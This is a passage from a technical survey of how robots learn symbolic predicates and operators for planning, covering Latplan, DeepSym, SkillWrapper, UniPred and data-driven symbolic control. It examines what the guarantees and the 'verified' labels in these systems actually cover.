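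Real robots also drift off their planned paths. To handle this, Shah and Srivastava (2022), in *Multi-Task Option Learning and Discovery for Stochastic Path Planning*, use reinforcement learning in a simulator to train a policy for each move between regions. They report that abstract plans are refinable "under fairly general conditions". On a new task, though, the search may choose a route before the robot has learned to travel it, so the abstract plan depends on later training succeeding.

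Chen, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Bilevel Policies over Symbolic World Models for Long-Horizon Planning*, define downward refinement for tasks with random outcomes. Every abstract policy that solves the task must have a corresponding low-level policy that also solves it, and each step of that low-level policy must either stay in the current abstract state or enter one that the abstract policy allows. The definition guarantees that a suitable low-level policy exists, but the neural network in their system, which learns by imitating demonstrations, may learn a different one.

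Critical regions for a robot's own position can't represent relations between objects. If someone moves a can, the gripper has to go to a different place to grasp it, so no single region stands for holding the can. In *From Reals to Logic and Back*, Shah, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) look for critical regions in relative positions instead, because the gripper's position relative to the can is much the same in every grasp. Each region becomes a predicate, and moves into and out of the regions become operators in a PDDL-like language.

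A planner can also compute the cells instead of learning them. *A general-purpose safe manipulator planning framework for diverse environments without retraining* (2026) describes a planner that divides a robot arm's joint positions into a grid and uses the arm's equations of motion to calculate where each control action moves the cells. Two positions that share a cell still share one after the same action. Over a finite planning horizon, the abstract model is therefore an exact bisimulation, and an abstract plan predicts every later cell correctly. This guarantee applies to the physical arm only to the extent that the equations describe its motion accurately.

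## A learned model of motion as the checker of symbolic plans

A robot that has neither a simulator nor equations of motion can learn to predict how objects move, and test its plans against those predictions. *Bilevel Planning with Learned Symbolic Abstractions from Interaction Data* (Dogangun, Kilic and colleagues, 2026) describes such a planner for a robot arm that stacks blocks. The planner uses two neural networks trained on the same recorded actions, one to supply the symbols and the other to accept or reject each plan before the arm moves. An accepted plan can still fail, whereas in bilevel search with a known simulator, an accepted plan always works in that simulator. The researchers measured how often accepted plans fail.

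### Planning over codes from an autoencoder

*Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space* (Asai and Fukunaga, 2017) describes Latplan, an early system of this kind that learns its symbols from images. Latplan trains on pairs of images that show a puzzle before and after a move, with no description of what a tile or a move is. An *autoencoder*, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from the code, turns each image into a row of bits, and Latplan treats each bit as a true-or-false symbol. It searches for a path from the code of the starting image to the code of the goal image, then turns each code along the path back into an image that a person can look at.

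The model also has to learn which moves are invalid, although its training images show only valid ones. Asai and Fukunaga generated a mixture of valid and invalid moves and trained a classifier to tell known valid moves from the mixture. On a sliding puzzle with handwritten digits, the classifier rejected 1.6% of valid moves and accepted 14.9% of invalid ones. It accepted about 6% of the invalid moves whose resulting states passed a second classifier.

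*Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space* (Asai, Kajino and colleagues, 2021) extended Latplan to write PDDL rules that any standard planner can use. A typical rule requires z36 to be true and z16 to be false, but these symbols may not correspond to anything a person would recognise. A symbol's value can also differ between two nearly identical pictures of the same state, so the planner treats one state as several. Asai and colleagues reduced this problem by training the network to leave a symbol false unless the picture gives strong evidence for it.

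Asai and colleagues point out that a plan's correctness is guaranteed "only with respect to the PDDL model". With one planner, Latplan found 270 plans, of which 256 were valid when programs checked them against each puzzle's rules. But they had chosen the network settings that gave the best results for each puzzle. Takata and Fukunaga (2023), in *Plausibility-Based Heuristics for Latent Space Classical Planning*, tried 60 settings on 20 digit puzzles. Only five settings gave valid plans for all 20. With another setting, the planner found a plan for every puzzle, but none was valid. One invalid plan in their paper includes a picture with two zeros and a smudge that could be a 2, a 3 or a 6.

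Picking a good setting requires a program that can recognise invalid plans, and anyone who has one probably knows the rules already. Takata and Fukunaga instead steered the search toward states whose pictures have about the same mix of light and dark pixels as the goal picture. With one poor setting, this raised the number of valid plans from 9 out of 20 to all 20. The comparison can detect a smudged digit, but not an illegal swap of two tiles, because the swap leaves the mix unchanged.

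### Symbols that predict what an action does

*DeepSym* (Ahmetoglu, Seker and colleagues, 2020) trained a network to predict the effects of actions, whereas an autoencoder's code has to record whatever helps to redraw the picture, whether or not it matters to the robot. A simulated robot poked balls, cubes, cups and cylinders. The network passed a depth image of each object through a *bottleneck* of two units that output only 0 or 1, then predicted how the object would move from those two bits and the choice of poke. The four possible codes came to represent objects that roll in any direction, objects that roll in one direction, objects that slide, and objects that slide and can hold something. Cubes and upright cylinders got the same code because they respond alike to every poke.

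The code leaves out anything that doesn't affect the result of the next action. When Ahmetoglu and colleagues applied DeepSym to the digit puzzle, its bits recorded the position of the blank and sometimes a neighbouring digit, since a move changes nothing else. The system's plans for solving the puzzle moved the blank to the right place without taking the other tiles into account. A plan checker would accept such a plan because the symbolic goal leaves out the positions of most tiles.

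Stacking blocks also requires symbols for how objects relate. *Discovering Predictive Relational Object Symbols with Symbolic Attentive Layers* (Ahmetoglu, Celik and colleagues, 2023) added bits for pairs of objects. The network computes each bit from the positions and types of the two objects, and information about one object reaches the prediction for the other only if the bit is 1. Training therefore favours bits that show which objects affect each other. One of the learned relations held only for blocks lined up along one axis, which in this setting mostly means blocks in the same stack. The others held for such a wide range of arrangements that they are hard to name.

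Ahmetoglu, Oztop and Ugur (2024), in *Symbolic Manipulation Planning with Discovered Object and Relational Predicates*, turned these bits into PDDL operators. They converted 160,000 recorded actions into symbols and grouped the records in which the same action started from the same symbols, ignoring which block was which. Each group became an operator, with the group's starting symbols as preconditions and its most frequent outcome as the effect. An outcome that occurred in 40% of a group's records could therefore be left out of the model. They also discarded operators with fewer than 50 records.

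### One hundred versions of the rules

Dogangun and colleagues keep every outcome of an action with its frequency, as PPDDL allows. If an action changed the symbols one way in 90 of 100 records and another way in the other 10, the operator lists both outcomes, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1.

The planner can't handle probabilities, so the program writes 100 ordinary PDDL models, sampling one outcome for each operator in each model. It runs the planner on all of them, counts how often each plan appears, and tests the most frequent plan first.

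These counts are a poor guide to whether a plan will work. Suppose the goal depends on the 10% outcome above. About 10 of the 100 models will contain that outcome. The planner will find the same plan in each of them and no plan in the other 90. The plan then makes up 100% of the plans found, although it works one time in ten. Whether it works this time depends on the exact positions of the blocks, which the symbols leave out.

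### Testing a plan before the arm moves

The second network, the *dynamics model*, does use the exact positions. It has the same design as the symbol network, except that its bottleneck units can take any value between 0 and 1. This reduces the average prediction error for one action from 3.34 cm to 2.01 cm. To test a plan, the program predicts how the first action will move every block, updates the positions, and repeats this for each later action. It accepts the plan if the predicted final arrangement is within 7 cm of the goal. If every candidate plan fails, the program searches directly through sequences of actions, using the dynamics model to predict each result.

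Dogangun and colleagues trained both networks on 160,000 random actions on a simulated table with two to four blocks. Each action picks up a block by its centre or one side and releases it on or beside a block. To create each test problem, they ran one to five random actions and used the resulting arrangement as the goal. The robot succeeds if every block ends up less than 5 cm from its goal position. The table gives success rates in percent. They left one-action problems out of the replanning experiment.

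| Actions used to create the goal | Most frequent outcomes only | 100 sampled models | Full system | Full system with replanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 72 | – | – |
| 2 | 45 | 55 | 82 | 91 |
| 3 | 34 | 44 | 74 | 85 |
| 4 | 28 | 36 | 67 | 80 |
| 5 | 22 | 29 | 60 | 72 |

Symbolic plans that passed the test succeeded 94.2% of the time, and 90.9% of those that failed it would have failed if the arm had carried them out on the table. Rejecting a good plan mostly wastes computing time, because the program then looks for another. But about one accepted plan in 17 is bad, and the arm carries it out.

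The system used a symbolic plan to solve about 60% of the problems. Planning for these took 6 milliseconds on average, compared with 0.93 seconds for direct search. The system saved no time on the rest because it had to run the direct search anyway. Its overall success rate did not differ significantly from that of direct search alone, so the benefit of the symbols was speed.

### What "verified" covers

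Dogangun and colleagues call an accepted plan "verified". Their 94.2% figure is better evidence for that label than a low prediction error on random single actions would be, because it comes from whole plans that the planner chose and the simulated arm carried out. If the planner tends to choose plans that exploit mistakes in the symbols, the figure already includes some of that effect. But the goals came from random actions much like those in the training data, so the figure may not hold for a taller tower or a new block shape.

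The two networks also learned from the same records, so neither has data on events missing from those records. If no recorded action ever knocked over a tall stack, the operators will predict that the stack stays up, and the dynamics model may well predict the same. A checker trained on separately collected data, or one based on physics, would be less likely to repeat the planner's mistake.

The 7 cm threshold is looser than the 5 cm threshold that defines success. Dogangun and colleagues chose it after comparing accuracy at different thresholds, because stricter ones worked poorly when there were more blocks and looser ones accepted too many bad plans when there were few. If they measured the final rates on the same problems, those rates are slightly better than they would be on new ones. In the 2024 system of Ahmetoglu and colleagues, the small blocks were 5 cm high. If these blocks are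 the same height, a plan predicted to leave one block a layer too low would miss the goal by only 5 cm and still pass.

Both the test and the definition of success depend only on positions. The system records each block's position and whether it is large or small, but not its orientation. A long block lying across its target instead of along it would count as correctly placed if its centre was in the right spot.

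The program checks only the final arrangement, whereas Silver and colleagues' planner compares the simulated state with the expected symbols after every skill. Suppose a plan's second step should leave the red block on the tower, but the dynamics model predicts that the block will fall off and that a later step will happen to put it back. The program would accept the plan, and someone reading the plan would believe that the block stays on the tower throughout. That mistake wouldn't matter much for a wooden block, but a glass could break when it fell.

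The program could add part of this check with little extra work, because it already predicts the positions after each action. It would still miss a collision during a movement that leaves everything in place. *Joint Discovery of Object and Action Symbols through Effect Prediction* (2026) takes a step toward detecting such collisions with a bottleneck network that predicts the whole trajectory of an effect, not just its end point.

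The 94.2% doesn't apply to plans from the direct search either. That search uses the dynamics model both to find a plan and to judge it, so it can choose a sequence that looks good only because the model is wrong. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that these plans are much less reliable. Even if the full system had solved every one-action problem, its average success rate would be about 77%. Accepted symbolic plans account for roughly 57 of those percentage points (94.2% of 60%), which leaves at most 20 for the 40% of problems that went to direct search. Direct search therefore solved no more than about half of its problems. These were the harder problems, which explains some of the difference.

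### Replanning after each action

Prediction errors build up over a plan, and the robot can remove them by looking at the table again. In the replanning experiment, if a complete plan missed the goal, the robot carried out only the first action, observed where the blocks were, and planned again from there. It could repeat this up to k − 1 times on a problem created with k actions. Success rose by 9 to 13 percentage points, reaching 72% on the longest problems.

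Part of this gain may come from having more attempts, since replanning began only after a plan had failed. A real robot can't put a fallen stack back as it was before trying again, and it wouldn't know k.

Direct search solved almost all the problems rescued by replanning. Dogangun and colleagues explain that symbolic planning usually fails because no learned operator covers a transition the plan needs, and looking at the table again doesn't supply one. They attribute such gaps to random exploration, which rarely produces the unusual transitions that long plans depend on. They suggest using the learned models to choose training actions, or starting with simple tasks and gradually adding blocks and actions. They also suggest varying the acceptance threshold with the problem, for example with the number of blocks.

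## Predicates written and judged by foundation models: SkillWrapper

Dogangun and colleagues' robot practised at random, which left gaps in the rules it learned, and its symbols had no names that a person could read. SkillWrapper, built by Yang and colleagues, tackles both problems with a *foundation model*, a large neural network trained on text and pictures (here, OpenAI's GPT-5). The model suggests which skills to practise, writes new predicates in English, and judges from camera images whether each predicate is true. SkillWrapper starts with a set of skills, a list of objects with their types, and a signal for whether each skill succeeded, but no predicates, rules or tasks.

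### Choosing what to practise

The robot learns in episodes. Before each episode, the foundation model proposes five sequences of about 15 skills each, and it is instructed to violate the skills' preconditions occasionally. A program scores the sequences on two measures.

*Balance* measures how close a sequence's predicted success rate is to a target r*, such as 0.5. The program uses the current rules to predict which skills in the sequence will succeed, computes the predicted fraction r̂ of successes, and gives the score −|r̂ − r*|. The robot needs some failures because if it always succeeds, it gets no evidence about what makes a skill fail.

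*Coverage* rewards pairs of consecutive skills that the robot has rarely tried. The program counts the pairs tried so far and calculates how much the new sequence would raise the entropy of those counts, which is highest when all pairs are equally common. If the robot has done Pick then Place three times and Pick then Stack once, doing Pick then Stack again raises the entropy by 0.11, while doing Pick then Place again lowers it by 0.06.

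The program drops any sequence that another one matches or beats on both measures, and picks at random among the rest.

### From a failed Stack to a new predicate

After each episode, the program looks for runs that its predicates can't explain. It asks for a new predicate in two situations:

- One run of a skill succeeded and another failed, but the rules predicted success for both.
- A success and a failure of the same skill changed the symbols in the same way.

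This is also how learning starts. When there are no symbols yet, no run can change one, so every success of a skill looks the same as every failure.

Yang and colleagues illustrate the process with the skill Stack, in a simulated kitchen where a robot makes burgers. Suppose the robot already has the predicates holding and hand_empty. It succeeds in putting a patty on a bare bun, but later fails to put the patty on a bun with lettuce on it. The rule for Stack predicted success both times because the patty was in the gripper. The foundation model receives the pictures taken before the two attempts and must propose one predicate that tells them apart. The prompt rules out vague properties such as is_graspable, which can't be seen in a picture. One predicate the system learned in the kitchen is top_surface_clear, which means that no other item rests on this one.

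The program then scores the candidate predicate by adding it provisionally, relearning the rules, and counting the runs they explain. A success counts if some rule allowed it, and a failure counts if no rule did. Suppose six attempts at Stack produced three successes, two failures on a covered bun, and one failure with an empty gripper. The rules explain four of the six attempts with holding alone, and all six once top_surface_clear is added.

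The program keeps a candidate if this share exceeds a threshold, which was 0.6 in the kitchen and 0.5 on physical robots. These thresholds are low, because when half the runs succeed, a rule that always predicts success already explains half of them. The published algorithm doesn't compare the score with the score without the candidate. In the example, a useless predicate would also pass, because the rules already explained 67% of the runs without it.

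To learn the rules, the program replaces particular objects with variables. It then forms operators much as Silver and colleagues' program does, with one for each group of successful runs that had the same effects, and with the facts common to their starting states as preconditions. Without its redundant conditions, the learned operator for Stack looks like this:

```
(:action stack
   :parameters (?r - robot ?a ?b - pickupable)
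   :precondition (and (holding ?r ?a)
                      (top_surface_clear ?a)
                      (top_surface_clear ?b))
   :effect (and (hand_empty ?r)
                (stacked_on ?a ?b)
                (not (holding ?r ?a))
                (not (top_surface_clear ?b))))
```

A reader who has never seen PDDL could probably work out most of this, but not symbol17 in the Playroom.

SkillWrapper drops an accidental fact from a skill's preconditions only if some successful run lacks that fact. In another experiment, a two-armed robot made a peanut butter sandwich, and the learned rule for spreading requires the jar to be in the left gripper. The robot had no skill for putting the jar down, so no run could show that spreading works without the jar in that gripper.

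Extra predicates make spurious preconditions more likely because they split the data into smaller groups. A fact that holds by chance in half of all states has a 1.6% chance of holding in all of six runs. If a superfluous predicate splits those runs into two groups of three, the fact has a 12.5% chance of holding throughout each group. Yang and colleagues saw this happen in the kitchen, where one unneeded predicate, on_cutting_board, split the data so finely that spurious preconditions stayed in the rules.

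### What the theorems cover

Yang and colleagues compare what each skill ω does with what its operators predict. I_ω is the set of states from which the skill succeeds, and Φ_ω is the set in which at least one of its operators applies. β_ω is the set of states that count as success, and Ξ_ω is the set that the operators predict after a success. Yang and colleagues call a model *correct* if Φ_ω = I_ω and Ξ_ω = β_ω for every skill.

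SkillWrapper's Proposition 1 states that a correct model is sound and complete, but soundness holds only for plans that never pass through an *effect-ambiguous* state, in which two operators for the same skill both apply and predict different results.

The printed kitchen rules contain such a case. Two operators describe placing a held item on an empty station. One, for items that can be cooked, also lists the item being on the stove's cooking surface as an effect. As printed, neither operator requires the station to be the stove. If the robot holds a patty and the cutting board is free, both apply, and the planner may choose the one whose effects place the patty on the stove. A plan checker would accept that step. This plan doesn't contradict the proposition, which doesn't cover it, but a person who had read only "sound and complete" would expect the proposition to cover it.

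By Theorem 1, the model agrees with all observed runs once the program has resolved every clash of the two types above. That is, for each run from s to s′, s is in Φ_ω exactly when it is in I_ω, and s′ is in Ξ_ω exactly when it is in β_ω. If the rules allowed a run that failed, that failure would clash with one of the successes from which the program had learned the rule. The rules can't forbid a run that succeeded, because each operator's preconditions held before every success in its group. The working system departs from this argument by discarding small groups as probable labelling errors, so the successes in them may have no operator.

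Theorem 2 applies to new runs from the same practice process. It assumes a finite set of N candidate models, fixed in advance, and a learned model that fits all the data from K episodes. Successive runs within an episode depend on each other because each starts where the last one stopped. The theorem therefore counts only runs at least k steps apart and adds a penalty for any remaining dependence. If k equals the length of the episode, the penalty is zero and each episode counts as a single observation.

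The chance that a given model with an average error above ε fits all K episodes is then at most e^(−Kε). Multiplying this by N, the usual correction for picking one model out of many, and setting the result to δ gives

K ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε

For N = 2²⁰ (about a million models), ε = 0.05 and 95% confidence, the robot needs (13.86 + 3.00) / 0.05 ≈ 337.2 episodes, which rounds up to 338. At 15 skills per episode, that is 5,070 skill executions.

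A million candidates is also very few for this problem. Yang and colleagues derive an upper bound on N from the numbers of predicates, objects and skills. With the kitchen's nine predicates, six objects and five skills, their bound would require more than 10¹⁵⁰ episodes, whereas the robot had five in the experiment. Even with a single candidate model, five episodes would certify only that the average error is at most 60%.

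Even if the robot completed the 338 episodes, an average error of 5% per step would allow a ten-step plan to contain a wrong prediction up to half the time, or 40% of the time if the errors are independent. The 5% is also an average over everything the robot practised. If Cook made up one in twenty practice runs, the model could be wrong about Cook every time and still meet the bound, and every plan that includes cooking might fail. Reducing ε to 1% takes 1,686 episodes.

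The proofs also have no term for labelling errors. They treat each predicate as a fixed function of the state, but a foundation model may give different answers about the same picture. They assume that skills are deterministic and that the camera can see everything that matters.

### Five episodes in the kitchen

Yang and colleagues tested the kitchen rules on 20 easy problems (at most 7 steps), 20 hard ones (at most 15 steps) and 10 impossible ones. A problem counted as solved if any of the first ten plans worked. After 75 practice runs, SkillWrapper solved about three quarters of the easy problems and about 40% of the hard ones. Operators that a human expert wrote after trying out the environment solved about 80% of the easy problems and a little under 60% of the hard ones. Learning and testing for all the experiments took about 9,300 calls to GPT-5, which cost $97.

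With a sound model and correct labels, the first plan would always work, so allowing ten plans hides some unsoundness, though probably not much. On the hard problems, an average of about six plans failed per problem, which is roughly what the unsolved problems alone contribute if each counts as ten. So when SkillWrapper solved a problem, it seems to have usually done so with the first plan.

SkillWrapper correctly returned no plan for every impossible problem, which Yang and colleagues treat as a measure of soundness. But a version of the system that practised with random skills also got all of these right, while it solved 5% of the easy problems and none of the hard ones. It seldom managed to cook or cut anything, so it had no operators for those skills and could find hardly any plans. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it was right for the wrong reasons. A robot with no operators would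 also get a perfect score on the impossible problems, because it could never find a plan.

A version that used the simulator's eight built-in predicates, with their exact truth values, solved as many easy problems as the expert's rules. But it solved only about one in six of the hard ones, and it returned plans for more than half of the impossible tasks. The eight predicates distinguish every state of the kitchen, but none of them means that an item has nothing on top, a condition that the rule for Pick needs. A learned operator lists facts about particular items, so it can't express this condition as a statement about all the items that might be there. As a result, the planner tried to pull food out from under other food, even with exact truth values.

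### Labels on real pictures

The labels themselves became the problem on physical robots. One robot arm had a mug, a teapot, a plate, a bowl and a sponge, and could pick, place, stack, pour and wipe. It practised for one episode in each of three small set-ups with only some of the objects, and then had to plan with all of them. The table gives the average percentages for SkillWrapper, the expert's operators, and ViLa, which asks a foundation model directly for the next skill.

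| Method | Problems in the practice set-ups | Problems with all objects | Impossible tasks recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillWrapper | 77 | 60 | 67 |
| Expert's operators | 67 | 53 | 47 |
| ViLa | 47 | 7 | 7 |

Each set had only five problems, so the gap between 60% and 53% is a third of a problem per run. The last column matters more for checking plans. SkillWrapper had previously caught all the impossible tasks, but here it missed about one in three.

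Yang and colleagues checked the labels by hand, counting a predicate as correct in a picture only if the foundation model labelled it correctly for every object. Average accuracy for this robot was 86.7%. Four of its six predicates were right in every picture. The other two, gripper_empty and holding, were right in 60%, so in the remaining 40% the abstract state was wrong about whether the robot had something in its hand. These two predicates caused all the planning failures. The mistakes all involved the sponge, perhaps because its colour was too close to the background.

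The two-armed sandwich robot did better, with an average accuracy of 98.5% over twelve predicates. Its planning improved over five episodes until it overtook both the expert's operators and ViLa. Even at that accuracy, about one picture in six would contain at least one wrong label if the errors were independent. Each problem comes as a start picture and a goal picture, so about 30% of problems would begin with at least one mistake. Not all of these mistakes would spoil a plan, but a single one about a precondition is enough to do so.

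The accuracy also changed with conditions that the symbols don't represent. Moving the camera further from the single arm reduced the accuracy of gripper_empty and holding from 100% to 80%. Under heavy shadow, the two-armed robot's label for whether the knife was in its container was right 73% of the time. With a smaller plate, the label for whether an item was on the plate was right 73% of the time, since the foundation model could mistake the plate for a saucer. Models newer than GPT-5, which dates from 2025, may well do better on these pictures, but an engineer would still have to measure the accuracy again for each camera position and each new set of dishes.

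### Other systems with readable predicates

SkillWrapper needs a robot that can fail repeatedly without breaking anything. Other researchers use foundation models with different kinds of help from people. *From Pixels to Predicates* (Athalye, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes Pix2Pred, which learns from a handful of demonstrations. *ExoPredicator* (Liang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) adds processes that continue without the robot, such as water heating in a kettle. *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents UniPred, in which a language model only makes suggestions and the robot's own data train the classifiers.

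| System | What people supply | What decides whether a symbol is true | Protection against wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillWrapper | Skills, object types, success signals | A foundation model looks at the image | Scores candidates on all runs, discards small groups |
| Pix2Pred | Skills, fewer than 15 demonstrations, goal predicates, a description of each object | A foundation model looks at the image, or a formula uses measured features | Selects from a large pool, softens the rule for preconditions |
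| ExoPredicator | Skills and their rules, basic predicates, one or two demonstrations | A short Python program that can query a foundation model | Probabilistic rules |
| UniPred | Skills, 20 real or 50–500 simulated demonstrations, goal predicates and fixed properties | A classifier trained on the demonstrations | Rejects predicates whose classifiers fit poorly |

VisualPredicator, an earlier system by Liang, Kumar and others, also writes its predicates as Python code. Yang and colleagues note that it starts from goal predicates, partly completed operators and a set of training tasks, and that its developers didn't test it on a physical robot.

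Pix2Pred can learn a model from videos of a person doing the task, and a Boston Dynamics Spot robot then used that model. The foundation model proposes facts about each demonstration, the program turns them into general predicates, and a search keeps those that make planning fast, as in Silver and colleagues' system. These demonstrations also contain only successes, so preconditions must be inferred from what the successes have in common. If the rule keeps only facts shared by every demonstration, a single wrong label deletes a precondition, so Athalye and colleagues use a softer version.

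In ExoPredicator, a wrong label merely makes the data less likely. Each rule has a weight W, and a separate weight W_F favours facts staying as they are. When a rule's effect is due, a false fact becomes true with probability

e^W / (e^W + e^(W_F))

If W exceeds W_F by 3, for example, this is about 95%. One contrary observation lowers the estimated weight a little but doesn't eliminate the rule. Each rule also has a distribution over delays and a list of conditions that must hold throughout, so a model can represent a jug filling some time after the tap is turned on, as long as the jug stays underneath. SkillWrapper's operators can't represent this, because they describe only the change from the start of a skill to its end. Liang and colleagues tested their system in five simulated environments.

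In UniPred, a language model proposes whether each skill makes a new symbol true (+1), makes it false (−1) or leaves it unchanged (0). For HandEmpty, it would propose −1 for picking, +1 for placing and 0 for wiping. A small network, not a foundation model, then labels the pictures. UniPred trains this network so that its labels change as proposed across the demonstrations. If the proposal is wrong, no feature of the pictures will fit it well, so the training error stays high, and UniPred gives the language model that error as feedback for its next attempt.

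Wang and colleagues compared UniPred with Pix2Pred on real photographs in two tasks, clearing and wiping a table and retrieving objects from clutter. UniPred found workable plans for 92% of the test problems in the first task and 98% in the second. Without prompts tailored to these tasks, Pix2Pred failed to propose HandEmpty and labelled the cluttered scenes inconsistently. Given a correct set of predicates, it reached 33% and 18%, which rose to 73% and 87% when the researchers also corrected some of its labels. UniPred had the advantage of training on pictures of the same kinds of scene, and the Pix2Pred runs used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Still, the results show that poor labels can cause planning to fail even with the right predicates, which complements the kitchen result, where a predicate was missing but the labels were perfect.

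On the physical robot, each task scored 1 for success on the first attempt, 1/2 on the second and 1/3 on the third. UniPred averaged 0.78 on the table and 0.87 in the clutter. A person choosing the skills for the same robot averaged 0.87 and 0.95, so part of UniPred's shortfall from a perfect score comes from the perception and controllers they shared.

Wang and colleagues also deal with facts about whole groups of objects. Wiping requires that no toys remain on the table, but picking up a toy makes this true only if it was the last one, so no fixed effect is right for every pick. UniPred's operators therefore change only basic facts, such as which toys are on the table, and UniPred computes "no toys on the table" from them after each step. In a simulated version of the task, this raised success on test problems from 0% to 93%. The same change raised the success of an older method that uses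 no language model from 0% to 92%.

### Whether the name matches the test

A person had to study averaged pictures to find out what a symbol meant in Konidaris and colleagues' mobile robot. SkillWrapper gives each predicate an English description, and the foundation model uses the predicate's wording to judge whether it is true in a picture. A person reading the same words may judge differently. A reader of the single arm's plans would take "holding" to mean that the gripper has hold of something, but the model's errors suggest that it tended to count something as held only if the grip was visible and the object wasn't the sponge.

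A predicate's wording can affect how well a foundation model judges it. The human expert described a clean plate as one that is "cleaned after wiping", which a single photograph can't show. SkillWrapper described it as a plate with no visible food traces. This difference may partly explain why the expert's operators, which did best in simulation, fell behind on the single arm. Yang and colleagues suggest that a foundation model interprets predicates better when it has written them itself.

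A predicate's name can also match its test perfectly when the rule that uses it is wrong. At the start of the sandwich task, the knife stood in a container, and the robot couldn't pick it up again after dropping it on the table. The expert explained this with is_upright, meaning that the knife is upright and graspable. SkillWrapper learned InContainer, meaning that the knife is partly inside another object. Both predicates fit all the data, but they differ for a knife lying flat in a wide bowl, where InContainer is true and the gripper would probably fail. English names help because a reader who knows how the gripper works could spot this problem, but checking only that the label InContainer is accurate would not reveal it.

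Writing a predicate in Python makes part of its test readable. For example, a predicate might check a measured height and then query a foundation model about whether a jug looks full. A person can verify the height comparison and read the exact query, but the code doesn't make the model's answer any more certain.

In Pix2Pred, the foundation model may answer "true", "false" or "unknown", and the program treats "unknown" as false. This is cautious for a predicate such as NoObjectsOnTop, since the robot won't wipe a table it can't see properly, but for a predicate such as Blocked it would let the robot go ahead without knowing. An auditor would need to check whether the default is cautious for each predicate.

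Redundant predicates help an auditor a little. The sandwich robot learned both Closed and LidOff for the jar, which are opposites. If the foundation model labels both true or both false for the same picture, at least one label must be wrong, and a monitor could stop the robot without knowing which. Yang and colleagues regard such opposites as a burden, because the foundation model has more labels to get right.

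UniPred loses most of this readability. Its symbols have names like P_toy_table_0, and they mean whatever the trained network responds to. When Wang and colleagues removed the names of the skills and known predicates from the prompts, test success in three simulated domains barely changed, from 92.3% to 91.9%, but learning took more than three times as long. The names helped the language model guess which effects to try, but the classifiers did not depend on them.

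Like the mobile robot's symbol for holding the bottle, a HandEmpty classifier trained this way could in principle respond to the arm's position instead of the gripper's contents. Wang and colleagues tested HandEmpty on 100 photographs with unfamiliar objects and backgrounds. The original classifier did poorly, but after they retrained it on altered copies of the original demonstrations, it was right 88% of the time.

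## Finite models of unknown dynamics with statistical guarantees

A classifier that is right 88% of the time can't support a proof about what a robot will do. Control engineers, who design controllers for machines such as motors, ships and power networks, get their proofs by dividing the space of continuous states into a grid of cells and treating each cell as one abstract state. The controller doesn't need a classifier, because it can find the current abstract state by comparing a few measured numbers with the cell boundaries. Researchers call this approach *symbolic control*, and its symbols are cell numbers rather than names.

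### A cart on five cells

Suppose a cart stands on a track 5 metres long with a drop at the far end. At each step it can stay still or drive exactly 1.3 metres forward. Its task is to stop in the last two metres of the track. An engineer divides the track into five one-metre cells, numbered 0 to 4, and for each cell lists every cell where the cart might end up after driving.

| Start cell | Position after driving | Possible next cells |
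|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 to 2.3 m | 1, 2 |
| 1 | 2.3 to 3.3 m | 2, 3 |
| 2 | 3.3 to 4.3 m | 3, 4 |
| 3 | 4.3 to 5.3 m | 4, the drop |
| 4 | 5.3 to 6.3 m | the drop |

Each list has to be an *over-approximation*, meaning that it includes every cell the cart can reach and possibly some it never reaches. A program then works backwards from the goal, as in reactive synthesis. Driving from cell 2 always ends in the goal, driving from cell 1 ends in the goal or in cell 2, and driving from cell 0 ends in cell 1 or 2. The controller is a table that assigns "drive" to cells 0, 1 and 2 and "stay" to cells 3 and 4. It gets the cart to the goal in at most three moves.

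If each move covered only 0.8 metres, the list for cell 0 would contain cells 0 and 1. The model would then allow the cart to stay in cell 0 forever, and the program would find no controller, even though the real cart leaves that cell within two moves. Half-metre cells would fix this, because every move would take the cart at least one cell forward. Over-approximation therefore gives a sound model but not necessarily a complete one. As *Complete Abstractions of Monotone Control Systems* (2026) explains, when the program finds no controller for a model that is only sound, engineers can't tell whether one exists for the real system.

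### Why the guarantee carries over

Write Δ(q, u) for the list of cells that can follow cell q under input u, and let R be the relation between each continuous state x and the cell that contains it. R is an *alternating simulation relation* if the following holds for every related pair (x, q) and every input u that the model allows in q. The real system must have an input v such that

for every x′ that can follow x under v, some q′ in Δ(q, u) has (x′, q′) ∈ R

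This means the list includes everything the real system can do. In a grid model, v is the same input as u. The full definition also requires every starting cell to correspond to a real starting state, and every state to lie within ε of the point that represents its cell. "Alternating" refers to a game in which the controller chooses an input and the environment then chooses among the possible results.

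The guarantee follows from what happens at each step. The controller finds the cart's cell, looks up the input in the table and applies it. The cart ends in one of the listed cells, and the table has an input for each of them because the program had to handle them all. So the cart always follows some path through the model, and the program has established that every such path reaches the goal.

This argument requires the controller to measure the state well enough to pick the right cell. It also covers only the moments when the controller reads the state, so a cart could fall into a narrow gap in the track between two readings.

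### Sampling each cell

Engineers normally compute the lists from the system's equations, which they may not have. *Symbolic Abstractions From Data* (Devonport, Saoud and Arcak, 2021) replaces the equations with trial runs. The method assumes that the system is deterministic and that engineers can start it from any state. For each cell and input, a program draws M random starting points in the cell, runs the system for one step from each, and lists the cells where the runs end.

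A list made this way can miss a cell that few starting points lead to, so Devonport and colleagues weaken the relation. In their PAC version, at least a fraction 1 − μ of the starting points in each cell must lead to a listed cell, and this must hold for all cells and inputs together with confidence 1 − δ. For n cells and k inputs, they need

M ≥ (1/μ) (n ln 2 + ln(nk/δ))

runs for each pair of cell and input. The term n ln 2 is there because n cells allow 2ⁿ different lists, and the formula corrects for picking one of them to fit the data.

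The method was tested on a simulated ship whose state is its position and heading. The ship had to pass two obstacles and reach a dock within two minutes. With 3,375 cells, 64 inputs, μ = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the formula gives 23,655 runs for each pair of cell and input, or 5.1 billion in all. The computer built the model in 18 hours and took four minutes to find a controller, which works from more than 92% of the state space. Each run covers five seconds, so a real ship would need about 800 years to collect the same data.

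The term n ln 2 accounts for almost all of these runs. If the engineers knew in advance which 100 nearby cells the ship could reach from each cell, 955 runs per pair would be enough. Devonport and colleagues suggest using such knowledge in future work.

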